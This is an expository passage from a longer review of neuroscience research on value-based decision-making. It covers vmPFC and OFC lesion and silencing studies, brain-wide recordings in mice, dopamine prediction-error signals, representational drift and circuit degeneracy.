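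People can make such circular choices even when they are still able to rank options. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, and picks the better option in each pair 95% of the time, choosing once from each pair will produce a circle about 5% of the time. If noise reduces their accuracy to 80%, this happens 16% of the time, although the underlying ranking is the same. When researchers had patients make the same choices repeatedly, the patients' preferences were more variable than normal but still basically transitive. The review suggests that the vmPFC keeps valuations stable, and that other areas such as the striatum can support choices without it.

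Damage may matter more when an option's value depends on a particular combination of features. If a person likes both fish and chocolate, but not together, adding the two values overestimates how much they would like chocolate-covered fish. Recent work cited in the review suggests that patients have trouble with such combinations, but not when each feature contributes to the value separately.

The review also covers evidence on whether the vmPFC puts social considerations on the same scale as food and money. Patients with vmPFC damage gave less money to strangers and returned less to people who had trusted them with it. They were also less consistent when choosing between potential spouses. These results fit the idea that the vmPFC helps to value other people and their welfare. Results on fairness and cooperation are less clear. Some studies found that patients rejected unfair offers more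 often than other people did, but a recent one found that they accepted them more often. In another study, patients cooperated more than healthy people did. Even if damage impaired social and economic choices equally, the vmPFC might still contain separate neurons for each.

Most patients had damage on only one side of the brain, so the other side may have compensated. The studies typically included about ten patients or fewer, and few compared vmPFC damage with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex. The mild deficits therefore don't show how well a person would choose without any vmPFC.

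### Species, region and stage of learning

A difference between rodents and primates can't explain the conflicting results, because the results from mice and rats also conflict. The choice of region explains only part of the conflict. Kuwabara and colleagues consider the lateral OFC of rodents equivalent to the central OFC that Ballesta and colleagues stimulated in monkeys, so silencing the medial OFC in rats may have targeted the wrong area. But silencing the lateral OFC didn't change the rats' choices either. The human studies mostly concern tissue closer to the midline, so they provide little evidence about the area that Ballesta and colleagues stimulated.

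A more promising explanation is that the choices were familiar. The rats knew all the pellets and had practised the comparisons before testing began. Each pair of flavours came in only 11 offers, so a rat could have learned a response to each offer without working out any values, as in the policies that Hayden and Niv describe. One of the *eLife* reviewers made a similar point, citing studies in which damage to the medial OFC affected only choices between options the subject had not compared before. Gardner and colleagues checked roughly the first 30% of each session, when a pair was least familiar, and found no effect. They acknowledged this was not a fair test, because the rats had met every pair during training.

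Familiarity doesn't fully explain the findings, though. Silencing the OFC disrupted the choices of mice that had also practised their task for weeks, and stimulating it changed the choices of highly trained monkeys. The OFC therefore contributes to familiar choices in at least some animals, even if rats can make them without it.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that all value-based choice needs the OFC or the vmPFC. There is stronger evidence that animals need the OFC to recalculate values when their needs or circumstances change, particularly when they have to judge what a cue now predicts. The mouse results are the main reason to think its role may be broader. A direct test would be to silence the same area by the same method in the same animals, first during practised choices between two foods and then just after they had eaten their fill of one.

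## Decision signals across the whole brain and dopamine as a teaching signal

An experiment on one brain region can miss others with the same function. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists in Europe and the United States, therefore recorded throughout the mouse brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Twelve laboratories inserted 699 probes into 139 mice and recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas, a count that includes clusters mixing the spikes of several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 clearly separated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them, from 201 regions.

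### What the brain-wide map contains

A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. The mouse got water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. The patch's contrast varied, and on some trials it was zero, so the mouse had to guess. It could still do better than chance, because the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for 20 to 100 trials and then, without warning, appeared mostly on the other. The mice were right on 81% of all trials and on 58.7% of those with an invisible patch.

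For each region, the researchers tested whether a decoder could predict several variables. They also counted the neurons that responded to each variable when the others stayed the same.

| Variable | When | Regions where decoding worked (of 201) | Regions with more responsive neurons than chance (of 201) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 100 ms after it appeared | 40 | 19 |
| Choice, left or right | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 172 | 120 |
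| Reward or error | First 200 ms after feedback | 198 | 193 |
| Wheel speed | From 200 ms before movement to 1 s after | 163 | not tested |

The signal for the side of the patch was the most localized of the four signals. The side affected 0.5% of neurons, while the choice affected 4%. The signal reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after 42, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 or more. The contrast with choice was smaller when the researchers pooled all the neurons recorded in a region across mice. With this method, they found signals for the side of the patch in 104 regions and for the choice in 115.

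Some of the strongest choice signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum, while many cortical areas had weaker ones. Richman and colleagues had also found more information about food and water choices in subcortical areas than in the cortex.

Other experiments in mice found different degrees of specialization among brain areas. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, found that after training, most brain areas accumulated visual evidence, though only in sparse groups of neurons. Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, found more specialization within the cortex. They decoded sounds selectively from the auditory cortex and choices from the secondary motor cortex, while medial prefrontal neurons combined choices with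 expected rewards.

### Separating decisions from movement

Movement affects activity in most of the brain, so a neuron that seems to signal a choice may only reflect the wheel turning. Angelaki and colleagues therefore looked for choice signals only before the wheel first moved. These signals can't come from feeling the wheel turn or seeing the patch slide across the screen. But neurons that prepare the turn are also active before the wheel moves, and the researchers accept that some of the signals may reflect this preparation.

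Wheel speed rises and falls in much the same way on every trial, so a decoder can predict it fairly well without much specific information. Decoding counted as significant only if it worked better for the mouse's own movements than for movements taken from other sessions.

The researchers could not separate the effects of reward from those of licking. When a mouse received water, activity in many regions oscillated together about ten times a second, in step with its licks. The researchers conclude that movement probably contributed more to this activity than reward did. Recording brain activity during the same licking movements after the mouse has drunk its fill, when water has lost its value, could help separate the two.

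### Expectations before the patch appears

The mice's guesses depended on a *prior*, here the probability that the patch will appear on the right, estimated before the mouse sees it. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, looked for this prior in neural activity during the half second ending 100 milliseconds before the patch appeared. An ideal observer's prior and neural recordings both change slowly over a session, so they can match by chance. The researchers therefore compared each result with results for invented sequences of trials that followed the same rules.

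They could decode the prior from 73 of 242 regions, when about 12 would pass by chance. After they added imaging data from the cortex and corrected for the number of regions tested, 58 remained. These included the visual thalamus and primary visual cortex as well as the OFC, the anterior cingulate cortex and motor areas. On trials with an invisible patch, the decoded prior also predicted which way the mice turned.

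Mice might adopt a different posture when they expect the patch on the right, and the neurons might reflect only that posture. Findling and colleagues could decode the prior from video of the mouse in 38% of the sessions they tested. They then subtracted the part of the prior that the video predicted and found that neurons still carried the rest. The same check on eye position gave a similar result in the visual areas. Movements that the cameras missed could still account for some of the signal.

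The mice seem to have estimated the prior from their own recent choices, not from where the patch had been. Their behaviour roughly fits the rule

new prior = prior + α(choice − prior)

where the choice is 1 for right and 0 for left, and α is about 0.18. Starting from 0.5, two right turns raise the prior to 0.59 and then 0.66, whether or not they earn water. This shortcut costs only 1.9% in performance compared with the ideal calculation.

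The prior is a belief about where the patch will appear, so finding it in many regions does not show that the mouse's goal, which was always water, is represented as widely.

### Choosing between money now and money later

Neuron activity in several human brain regions also predicts choices. Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues (2025), in *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, recorded from nine people who had electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment. On each trial, the person chose between $10 after a delay and a smaller amount right away. The researchers trained decoders on the activity of 193 neurons shortly before each choice.

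| Region | Neurons | Share that predicted the choice | Average accuracy of one such neuron at its best moment | Accuracy of these neurons together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFC | 50 | 96% | 60% | 78% |
| Amygdala | 68 | 75% | 58% | 73% |
| Hippocampus | 75 | 68% | 59% | 74% |

Most neurons therefore each carried a very small amount of information about the choice. The combined scores are probably too high, because the researchers pooled neurons from different people after selecting the neurons that predicted the choice and the moment when each predicted it best. A neuron that responded only to the amount of money offered immediately would also have predicted the choice, since people take the immediate offer more often when it is larger.

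Most of the neurons in each region also distinguished easy choices from hard ones, in which the two options were worth within $1 of each other to that person. In people who strongly preferred immediate money, the combined activity of neurons in the hippocampus predicted choices less accurately, while that of neurons in the amygdala predicted them more accurately. This difference is tentative because the study had only nine participants.

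### A signal in many regions

Angelaki and colleagues mention corollary discharge, in which one region sends copies of its signal to others, as a possible source of their choice signals. Suppose one midbrain region determines a choice and sends a copy to nine others so that they can prepare for the movement. A decoder could read the choice from all ten regions, but silencing any of the nine would not change the choice.

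Angelaki and colleagues say their data can't determine what each system contributes, but they also say the data rule out the idea that only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. Recordings can't establish the second claim, because a small set of regions could make the decision while the rest receive copies of it.

Findling and colleagues tried to trace how information about the prior travels using *Granger causality*, which tests whether past activity in one region improves predictions of activity in another. They found influences in both directions between the cortex and deeper structures, and more loops among regions than expected by chance. But with this method, one region can appear to drive another when an unrecorded region drives both at different delays.

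### The reward prediction error

A signal with a single source could be centralized even if the activity it shapes is spread across the brain. The midbrain has relatively few dopamine neurons, but their fibres branch over large parts of the forebrain. In the standard theory, these neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between what the animal gets and what it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

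Here s is the previous situation, s′ is the new one, r is the reward received on the way, and V and γ are the value and discount factor from reinforcement learning. In 1997 Schultz and colleagues published recordings from monkeys that learned to expect juice or a piece of apple after a light. In the table, the reward is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the monkey can't predict when the light will come on.

| Event | δ before training | δ after training |
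|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | not expected | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes how the neurons followed this pattern. At first they fired more in response to the reward, and later in response to the light. Their activity dipped when an expected reward did not come.

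If a single δ covers food, water and safety, r must measure all of them on one scale. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* provides evidence of such a scale for different amounts of the same reward. One gamble gave 0.5 or 0.8 ml and the other gave 0.1 or 1.2 ml, each with equal probability, so both averaged 0.65 ml. A learning model trained on the recorded dopamine responses assigned a higher value to the riskier gamble, which the animal also preferred.

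Not all researchers accept the theory. Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues propose that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. They report that their model predicted dopamine release better than the standard theory did in 11 experiments. Joe Paton told The Transmitter that adjusted versions of the standard theory can explain most of the same data. Namboodiri objects that no single version explains all of it.

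### How dopamine neurons differ

In the standard theory, every dopamine neuron should signal the same error. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* by giving mice one of seven amounts of liquid at random. The same 5-microlitre reward raised firing in 13 of 40 neurons and lowered it in 10. Noise alone doesn't explain this variation, because the amount at which each neuron switched from a decrease to an increase was similar in separate halves of the data.

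Their explanation is that neurons give different weights to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10 drops, with equal probability, and a neuron's prediction V rises by α₊ times each positive error and falls by α₋ times the size of each negative one. It stops changing on average when

α₊(10 − V) = α₋V, so V = 10α₊ / (α₊ + α₋)

With equal weights, V settles at the average of 5. If α₊ is four times α₋, it settles at 8, and if α₋ is four times α₊, it settles at 2. A surprise reward of 6 drops then produces errors of +1, −2 and +4 in the three neurons. Many such neurons together can represent the whole range of possible rewards instead of only their average. Dabney and colleagues found the predicted relation between a neuron's weights and its switching point. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in the anterior cingulate cortex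 of primates.

This diversity is compatible with a common currency, because all the neurons predict amounts on the same scale. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* likewise describes the prediction-error response as fairly uniform, varying between neurons in only one parameter.

Other differences are harder to fit to a single scale. In a virtual maze, Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues found dopamine neurons that responded to visual cues, movements or other parts of the task. Daw, Witten and colleagues later proposed that each neuron receives only some of the information used to predict reward and computes an error from that part. Suppose a tone contributes 2 drops to the prediction and a place contributes 3, and the mouse then gets 6. If a tone neuron and a place neuron each receive half of the reward signal, their errors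 are 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 − 3 = 0. These add up to the overall prediction error, 6 − 5 = 1, which is spread across the neurons rather than located in any one of them. Joshua Dudman, who favours a different theory, told The Transmitter that the model matches the data only qualitatively.

*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found dopamine signals in the dorsomedial striatum that were specific to visual features, as this model predicts, but these signals could also have come from a visual area in the midbrain.

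The dopamine signal also varies with the brain region that receives it. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* found signals resembling prediction errors in all three parts of the striatum it examined, but with different biases towards positive or negative errors. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* found that dopamine reflected both stimulus intensity and prediction error in the striatum, amygdala and medial prefrontal cortex, but that expectations had more influence in the striatum than in the other two.

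Some dopamine responses don't concern the amount of reward. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that dopamine neurons in rats fired more when a reward's flavour changed unexpectedly, as well as when the rats got extra drops. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) measured dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another. Release also tracked errors in these predictions, before either cue had any connection with reward.

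### Learning to repeat an action

Another kind of dopamine signal seems to leave value out entirely. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a sound was mostly high or low. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, and concluded that it signals an *action prediction error*:

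action prediction error = 1 − predicted probability of the action taken

If a mouse turns left half the time when it hears a high-pitched sound, turning left produces an error of 0.5. Once it turns left 95% of the time, the error falls to 0.05. The size of the reward does not affect the error.

Dopamine release during the turn shrank as the mice learned, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning angle. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on this release, but they did change dopamine release in the ventral striatum, which followed reward prediction errors.

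To test whether the signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice made a choice. The mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice after the same sound. Stimulation did not affect the choice on the same trial, and stimulation at the time of the outcome did not affect learning. The mice also didn't seek out or avoid places where they received stimulation, which suggests that it was neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

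A system that learned only from action prediction errors could not master the task, since a mouse that started out choosing at random would learn to keep doing so. In the researchers' model, a reward-learning system first finds the right action, and the value-free system then learns to repeat it. Experiments in the mice support this order. Inhibiting neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but began to change choices consistently once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time. In trained mice, silencing the tail of the striatum with a drug impaired performance, while the same drug in the dorsomedial striatum did not, though the researchers tested that site in only three mice.

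The tail of the striatum may also have other functions. Other laboratories found that dopamine there responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in the same mice. Separate groups of dopamine neurons might carry the two signals.

### One teaching signal and many learned associations

Even if every dopamine neuron signalled the same error, the brain would not have to store a single objective. In a simple version of the theory, each connection between neurons changes according to

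change in strength = α × δ × recent activity of the connection

Suppose a mouse hears a high sound, turns left and gets unexpected water, so that the prediction error δ is 1, and the learning rate α is 0.1. An active connection from the sound to the left turn grows by 0.1, and so does an active connection elsewhere that links the port with water. An inactive connection doesn't change. All three received the same signal, but the brain has stored an action in one place and a prediction in another. Neither of the strengthened connections records how much water is worth compared with food.

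That comparison has to take place wherever the brain computes r. Bacharach and colleagues found that hunger shifts dopamine release towards food, so r seems to depend on the animal's current needs. This supports a shared scale during learning but, as in Sripada's dispute with Hayden and Niv, it doesn't show that the animal uses that scale when it chooses.

Learning may not require dopamine to spread widely. McGregor, Yee and colleagues (2026) found in *Distinct forms of dopamine transmission control locomotion and learning* that dopamine reaches neurons in the striatum in two ways, one diffuse and one confined to nearby targets. Eliminating the diffuse form reduced movement, but the local form was enough for learning.

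A brain with several teaching signals can still have a single objective. The partial errors in Daw and Witten's model add up to one reward prediction error, and the varied predictions that Dabney and colleagues describe all concern the same reward. Action prediction errors are different because they contain no reward term. They preserve whatever the animal already does, including actions it first learned in order to get water.

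A trained mouse can therefore still seem to be choosing in order to get water when it is mostly repeating what it did before. A devaluation test should distinguish the two, because models with a value-free system predict that the mouse will be slow to change its behavior. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the corresponding part of the primate striatum showing that learned responses lasted more than 100 days without reward.

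## Neural codes that drift while behaviour stays stable

Animals can keep a learned response for months, but when researchers follow the same neurons for weeks, they often find *representational drift*, a gradual change in which neurons encode what while behaviour stays the same. Many of the recordings described so far couldn't show whether this happens, because the researchers sampled different neurons in each session.

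### A month in the parietal cortex

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White or black walls at the start signalled whether a left or a right turn at the end would bring a reward. The mice performed almost perfectly. For about a month, the researchers followed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps to turn what an animal sees into movement. They used calcium imaging, in which active neurons light up under a microscope.

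On any one day, the neurons fired in a sequence that covered the whole run, and about 29% of them fired differently on white and black trials. The sequence looked much the same each day, but the neurons in it changed. Only about 2% of neurons fired differently on the two kinds of trial every day that the researchers could identify them. Others started or stopped doing so, or began to fire at a different point in the maze.

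Changes in the mice's behaviour don't easily explain this drift. Driscoll and colleagues modelled each neuron's activity from the mouse's running, its position, the type of trial and the rewards. A model fitted on one day predicted the neuron's activity well on neighbouring days but poorly weeks later, so the relation between activity and behaviour had changed. The mice also weren't relearning the task each day, since they did well from the first few trials.

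The task also depended on this area. In other mice, silencing it cut accuracy from about 85% to just above chance, even weeks after they had learned the task, though the silencing may have spread to neighbouring tissue.

Decoders trained on one day became less accurate on later days but stayed above chance, because only about 5% of neurons reversed their preference. Suppose a decoder adds up the spikes of 100 neurons that each fire one extra spike on white trials. Some weeks later, 50 of them still do, 45 have no preference and 5 fire one extra spike on black trials instead. The difference between white and black trials has shrunk from 100 spikes to 50 − 5 = 45, so the decoder still performs above chance, but noise causes more errors. Neurons that have since gained a preference don't improve its accuracy, because the decoder gives them no weight.

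### Changes that leave the output alone

Whether drift disturbs behaviour depends on how later areas read the neurons. Suppose a later area takes a weighted sum of two neurons' spikes, as a linear decoder would, and the weights are fixed. One day the neurons fire 2 and 1 spikes in a certain situation, and some weeks later they fire 1 and 2 in the same situation.

| Readout weights | Output when the neurons fire (2, 1) | Output when they fire (1, 2) |
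|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| (1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

If the readout weights both neurons equally, the second neuron's gain makes up for the first neuron's loss. Changes that leave the output the same lie in the readout's *null space*. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes theoretical work proposing that drift might occur mainly in this null space.

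A large population makes this easier. With 100 neurons and one readout, activity can change in 99 independent directions without affecting the output, and on average only 1% of the squared size of a random change lies along the direction that matters. Driscoll and colleagues therefore argue that nothing has to coordinate the changes to keep them mostly harmless. (The same freedom allows different individuals to perform the same function with different circuit parameters.)

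Small errors still add up. If the changes are random and independent from day to day, the typical error in the output is five times as large after 25 days as after one. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026) also cites a growing number of studies that found drift in directions that do affect the readout.

Driscoll and colleagues conclude that a fixed readout could perform better than chance, but that a more accurate one would probably have to change along with the neurons. However, their decoders used at most about 100 neurons, and performed better the more they used. The mouse's brain can draw on many more neurons, so a fixed readout might work better there than in the analysis.

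### Readouts that adapt

In the two-neuron example, the readout could restore its output of 2 by changing its weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1). But a later area receives only the neurons' activity. A change in that activity could reflect a change in either the code or the outside world, and the area needs some way to distinguish the two.

Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, studied this problem in a simulated population in which each neuron responds most strongly to one direction. Their decoder receives the neurons' true preferred directions only on the first day. After that, it uses correlations between the neurons' activity to track changes in their preferences. Two neurons that prefer similar directions tend to fire together, so a change in which neurons fire together suggests that some preferences have changed. Correlations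 alone can't determine the new preferences, because rotating every neuron's preference by 30 degrees would leave the correlations unchanged. The decoder therefore estimates the preferences that best fit both the day's correlations and its estimate from the day before.

This works better when a few neurons drift a lot than when many drift a little. Imagine that the preferences of ten neurons shift by a total of 90 degrees overnight. If each shifts by 9 degrees, and the decoder can measure each neuron only to within about 10 degrees, it can't separate the drift from noise. If one neuron shifts by the full 90 degrees, the change is obvious, and the decoder can use the nine unchanged neurons to work out the tenth's new preference.

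In the simulations, the adaptive decoder stayed accurate long after a fixed one had fallen to chance. It always performed better with jumps than with gradual drift when the drift rate and number of neurons were the same. Its errors eventually built up, but more slowly in larger populations.

Micou and O'Leary then looked for jumps in real recordings. They attributed 73.6% of the changes in Driscoll's parietal data to jumps, compared with 57.8% in recordings from the mouse visual cortex, where drift is slower. They expected this pattern because fast drift is harder to correct unless it comes in jumps. But each estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the two experiments used different tasks, so Micou and O'Leary call the comparison preliminary.

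Jumps would make drift easier to correct, but they don't show that any brain area corrects it. Micou and O'Leary offer their decoder as an upper limit on what a brain could achieve, not as a description of how one works. To find out whether a brain area corrects drift, researchers would have to record simultaneously from a drifting population and the area that reads it.

Godin and Thivierge built a network that adapts its own readout. Their learning rule continually estimates the main patterns of activity in the network and adjusts the output weights only along those patterns. However, the rule needs to be given the correct output during learning, and it uses information that a single connection between neurons would not normally have. If brains rely on this kind of feedback, drift should most harm skills that an animal rarely practises. Driscoll and colleagues likewise suggest that an animal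 could lose an association if it went too long without practising it.

### Drift in four areas at once

In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tested whether different areas drift independently. As each of six mice walked a set path through a figure-8 maze, a robot carried a microscope above its head. Over 47 days, the researchers imaged more than 110,000 neurons in the visual, somatosensory, motor and retrosplenial cortex.

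They compared the population's activity at the same place in the maze in different sessions. Its similarity roughly followed

similarity = 0.505 × e^(−n/9.51)

where n is the number of sessions between the two recordings. It therefore halved about every 6.6 sessions, or 23 days. All four areas drifted at similar rates. They also departed from this curve together, so that if one area had changed unusually much between two sessions, the others tended to have done so too. The average correlation between areas was 0.66, and it was still 0.58 after the researchers allowed for changes in how the mice moved. A single microscope recorded all four areas, so differences in image quality from one session to the next could also have contributed.

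Peters and colleagues propose that the relationships between states stay stable as the neural code drifts. They divided the maze into 36 stretches and measured how similar the activity in each stretch was to the activity in every other. This pattern of similarities hardly changed between sessions, with an average correlation of 0.96. Applying a single rotation or reflection to the whole population's activity in one session also raised its correlation with the activity in another from 0.33 to 0.98.

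Suppose the two imaginary neurons fire (2, 1) at the start of the maze and (1, 3) at the reward, and after some weeks such a transformation swaps their roles, so they fire (1, 2) at the start and (3, 1) at the reward. The distance between the two patterns is unchanged. A readout with weights (1, 1) still gives 3 for the start and 4 for the reward. But a readout with weights (1, 0), which used to give 2 for the start and 1 for the reward, now gives 1 and 3, reversing their order.

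Preserved relationships are therefore not enough to keep every fixed readout working. Peters and colleagues found the right rotation by matching activity at known places in the maze, and a later brain area would need some other way to find it. Part of the stability may also arise simply because activity changes smoothly as a mouse walks, which makes neighbouring stretches look alike in almost any session. The researchers' comparison with shuffled stretches doesn't control for this, because shuffling separates neighbours.

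### More stable codes for movement

Recordings from motor areas often show less drift. *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* reports that single neurons in the motor cortex and striatum of rats kept the same relation to movement for at least 20 days. *From monkeys to humans* describes work by Gallego and colleagues showing that the main patterns of activity in monkeys' motor cortex kept a stable relation to behaviour for months and even years. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to two people who imagined reaching for targets over 1,106 and 871 days.

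The results from monkeys and people contradict the mouse results less than they seem to. In both the monkey and human studies, the researchers first aligned the activity mathematically across days, much as Peters and colleagues did with their rotation. The population's pattern was stable after alignment, but individual neurons could have changed a good deal.

Researchers also can't easily be sure that an electrode is recording the same neuron months later. In *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties*, Lu, Stealey and colleagues (2026) tracked neurons in two monkeys' motor areas for more than three months, matching them by the shape of their electrical spikes. The shapes stayed stable, which matching by shape would tend to ensure, but the timing of spikes and the neurons' preferred movements sometimes shifted gradually.

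Sensory areas also vary in how stable their responses are. According to *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, responses to the orientation of simple visual patterns seem stable for weeks, while responses to smells drift unless the animal encounters those smells often.

### Changes in where the eyes look

Some apparent drift may come from behaviour that researchers didn't measure. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 people who looked freely at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. Some photographs appeared in every session. The further apart two sessions were, the more people changed which parts of the same photograph they looked at.

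Yuan and colleagues tested how this could affect neural activity using an artificial network that resembles the primate visual system. They dimmed the parts of each photograph that a person had looked at less and fed the result to the network. Its activity drifted from session to session in all four layers they examined, which correspond to successive visual areas, even though its connections never changed.

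Changes in gaze are therefore enough to produce apparent drift, at least in a model. The study included no brain recordings, so it doesn't show how much of the drift in real brains has this cause. Yuan and colleagues point out that drift in the visual cortex appears mostly with films and natural images, which give an animal more to explore than simple striped patterns do. They also cite work in which allowing for running speed and pupil size reduced the measured drift in several cortical areas. Neither the model that Driscoll and colleagues fitted nor the movement measurements of Peters and colleagues included gaze, so both results are open to this objection.

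### Drift with and without new connections

If some drift does originate inside the brain, changing connections between neurons are an obvious possible cause. Driscoll and colleagues cite imaging studies, some of which found that only a small fraction of these connections lasted for weeks. A shifting code might make room for new learning. When the team taught their mice a new cue, the neurons that responded to it were more likely than others to have responded recently to the familiar cues, yet the old code drifted no faster from day to day than before. The review *Memory engram stability and flexibility* lists making room for learning alongside two other ideas, that drift marks when an experience happened and that it is simply a fault the brain has to correct.

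Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose that much of the drift could occur without any change in connections. A neuron's *excitability*, the ease with which a given input makes it fire, also varies over time. In their model, neurons that carry similar information inhibit one another. When one becomes less excitable, it fires less and inhibits the others less, so they fire more and take over some of the stimuli it used to respond to.

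This could produce the harmless change in the two-neuron example. The first neuron becomes less excitable and drops from 2 spikes to 1, while the second is released from inhibition and rises from 1 to 2. A readout with weights (1, 1) still receives a total of 3. An experimenter would see the neurons' preferences shift even though every connection stayed the same.

In a simulated network of 2,592 neurons, small changes in excitability made neurons join and leave the code at about the rate seen in experiments, while the network's own output stayed accurate. Decoders fitted to one day's activity did poorly on other days. A decoder trained on many days did almost as well as possible, because its weights worked whichever neurons were most excitable. So when an experimenter's decoder fails, the brain's own readout may still work.

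The model also predicts a difference that could distinguish the two causes. A less excitable neuron can shift its neighbours' preferences only so far, so preferences should change by a limited amount however long researchers record. If random changes in connections cause the drift, a neuron's preference should eventually end up anywhere. Haimerl and Machens report that published data from monkeys' motor cortex look more like the first case, although their simulation had more neurons that hardly changed than the data did.

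### Long recordings in the prefrontal cortex and OFC

Neural codes may drift less in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex. Muysers, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules*, trained eight mice in an M-shaped maze, where the smell of vanilla or coconut signalled whether food was at the end of the left or the right arm. They imaged neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex on 13 days over a 24-day period. A decoder trained on data from the first day could still identify which arm a mouse was heading for on the last day, and about 15 neurons were enough for roughly 80% accuracy. The neurons' responses to position drifted slowly, changing as much over a week without the task as over a week of daily practice.

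The researchers then swapped the meanings of the two smells for six of the mice, and later swapped them back. Decoders trained under the original rule still worked after each swap, up to 68 days after the mice had first learned the task. The activity of these neurons therefore reflected the mouse's route rather than the rule linking smells to arms.

Muysers and colleagues analysed only neurons that were active on every recording day, about 48% of the total, which favours stable cells. This selection may not explain the whole difference from the parietal cortex. Even among neurons that Driscoll and colleagues identified on at least 15 days, only about 7% kept a consistent relation to behaviour over 10 to 20 days, though the two studies measured stability differently. Muysers and colleagues also imaged a deeper layer of the cortex than Driscoll and colleagues did.

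Neural codes in the prefrontal cortex seem to stabilise after learning. In *Formation of task representations and replay in mouse medial prefrontal cortex*, researchers imaged mice for eight weeks as they learned a similar task. Neurons carried information about the chosen arm throughout, but how they represented it changed considerably.

Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023), in *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex*, came closer to measuring value. Their mice learned that some smells always led to a reward, others led to one half the time and others never did. The researchers recorded with electrodes and found neurons that tracked these probabilities in every region they sampled, including the olfactory and motor cortex. They also imaged 371 medial prefrontal neurons on three days of training and found that the neurons largely kept their responses, including a preference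 for smells that were more likely to bring a reward. But three days may be too short to reveal drift, since Driscoll's parietal neurons were also fairly consistent from one day to the next, and their drift became obvious only over weeks.

There is less evidence from the OFC. Muysers et al. and Ottenheimer et al. both cite studies that found stable OFC responses to reward-predicting cues. *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex* describes rats that learned a series of conflicting rules. The OFC kept a representation of earlier learning, while individual neurons changed their selectivity according to the current rule. Those changes came with new learning, so they don't count as drift.

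### Whether codes for goals drift

Most long recordings measure neural activity related to where an animal is, what it senses or how it moves, while the reward stays the same. In the M-shaped maze, both arms led to the same food, so a neuron that distinguished left from right encoded a route to the goal rather than the goal itself. The parietal results show that a brain can maintain a learned behaviour while the neurons that support it change. They don't show whether a code for hunger, thirst or the value of food would change as much, and the prefrontal results give some reason to think it might change less.

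Drift would not rule out a unified code for goals. Downstream brain areas could adapt to the drift, or read only the combinations of neurons that stay the same, so the code would keep its meaning for the animal. Researchers would find the code harder to read, because a decoder that identified the animal's goal one month might get it wrong the next.

Richman and colleagues recalculated their goal dimension for every session, so their results do not show whether the same neurons distinguished water from food across days. Following individual neurons for several weeks in mice that choose between the two would answer this question. The researchers would also need to track the animals' eyes and faces to avoid mistaking a new habit of looking or moving for a change in the code.

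## Different circuit parameters that produce the same function

Drift changes which neurons support a behaviour within one animal, but circuits can also differ between animals that behave alike. This is an example of *degeneracy*, the ability of structurally different circuits or parameter settings to produce the same function. In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished it from *redundancy*, in which identical copies do the same job. Two electric heaters in a house are redundant, while an electric heater and a wood stove are degenerate. Either pair can heat the house, but only the wood stove works during a power cut.

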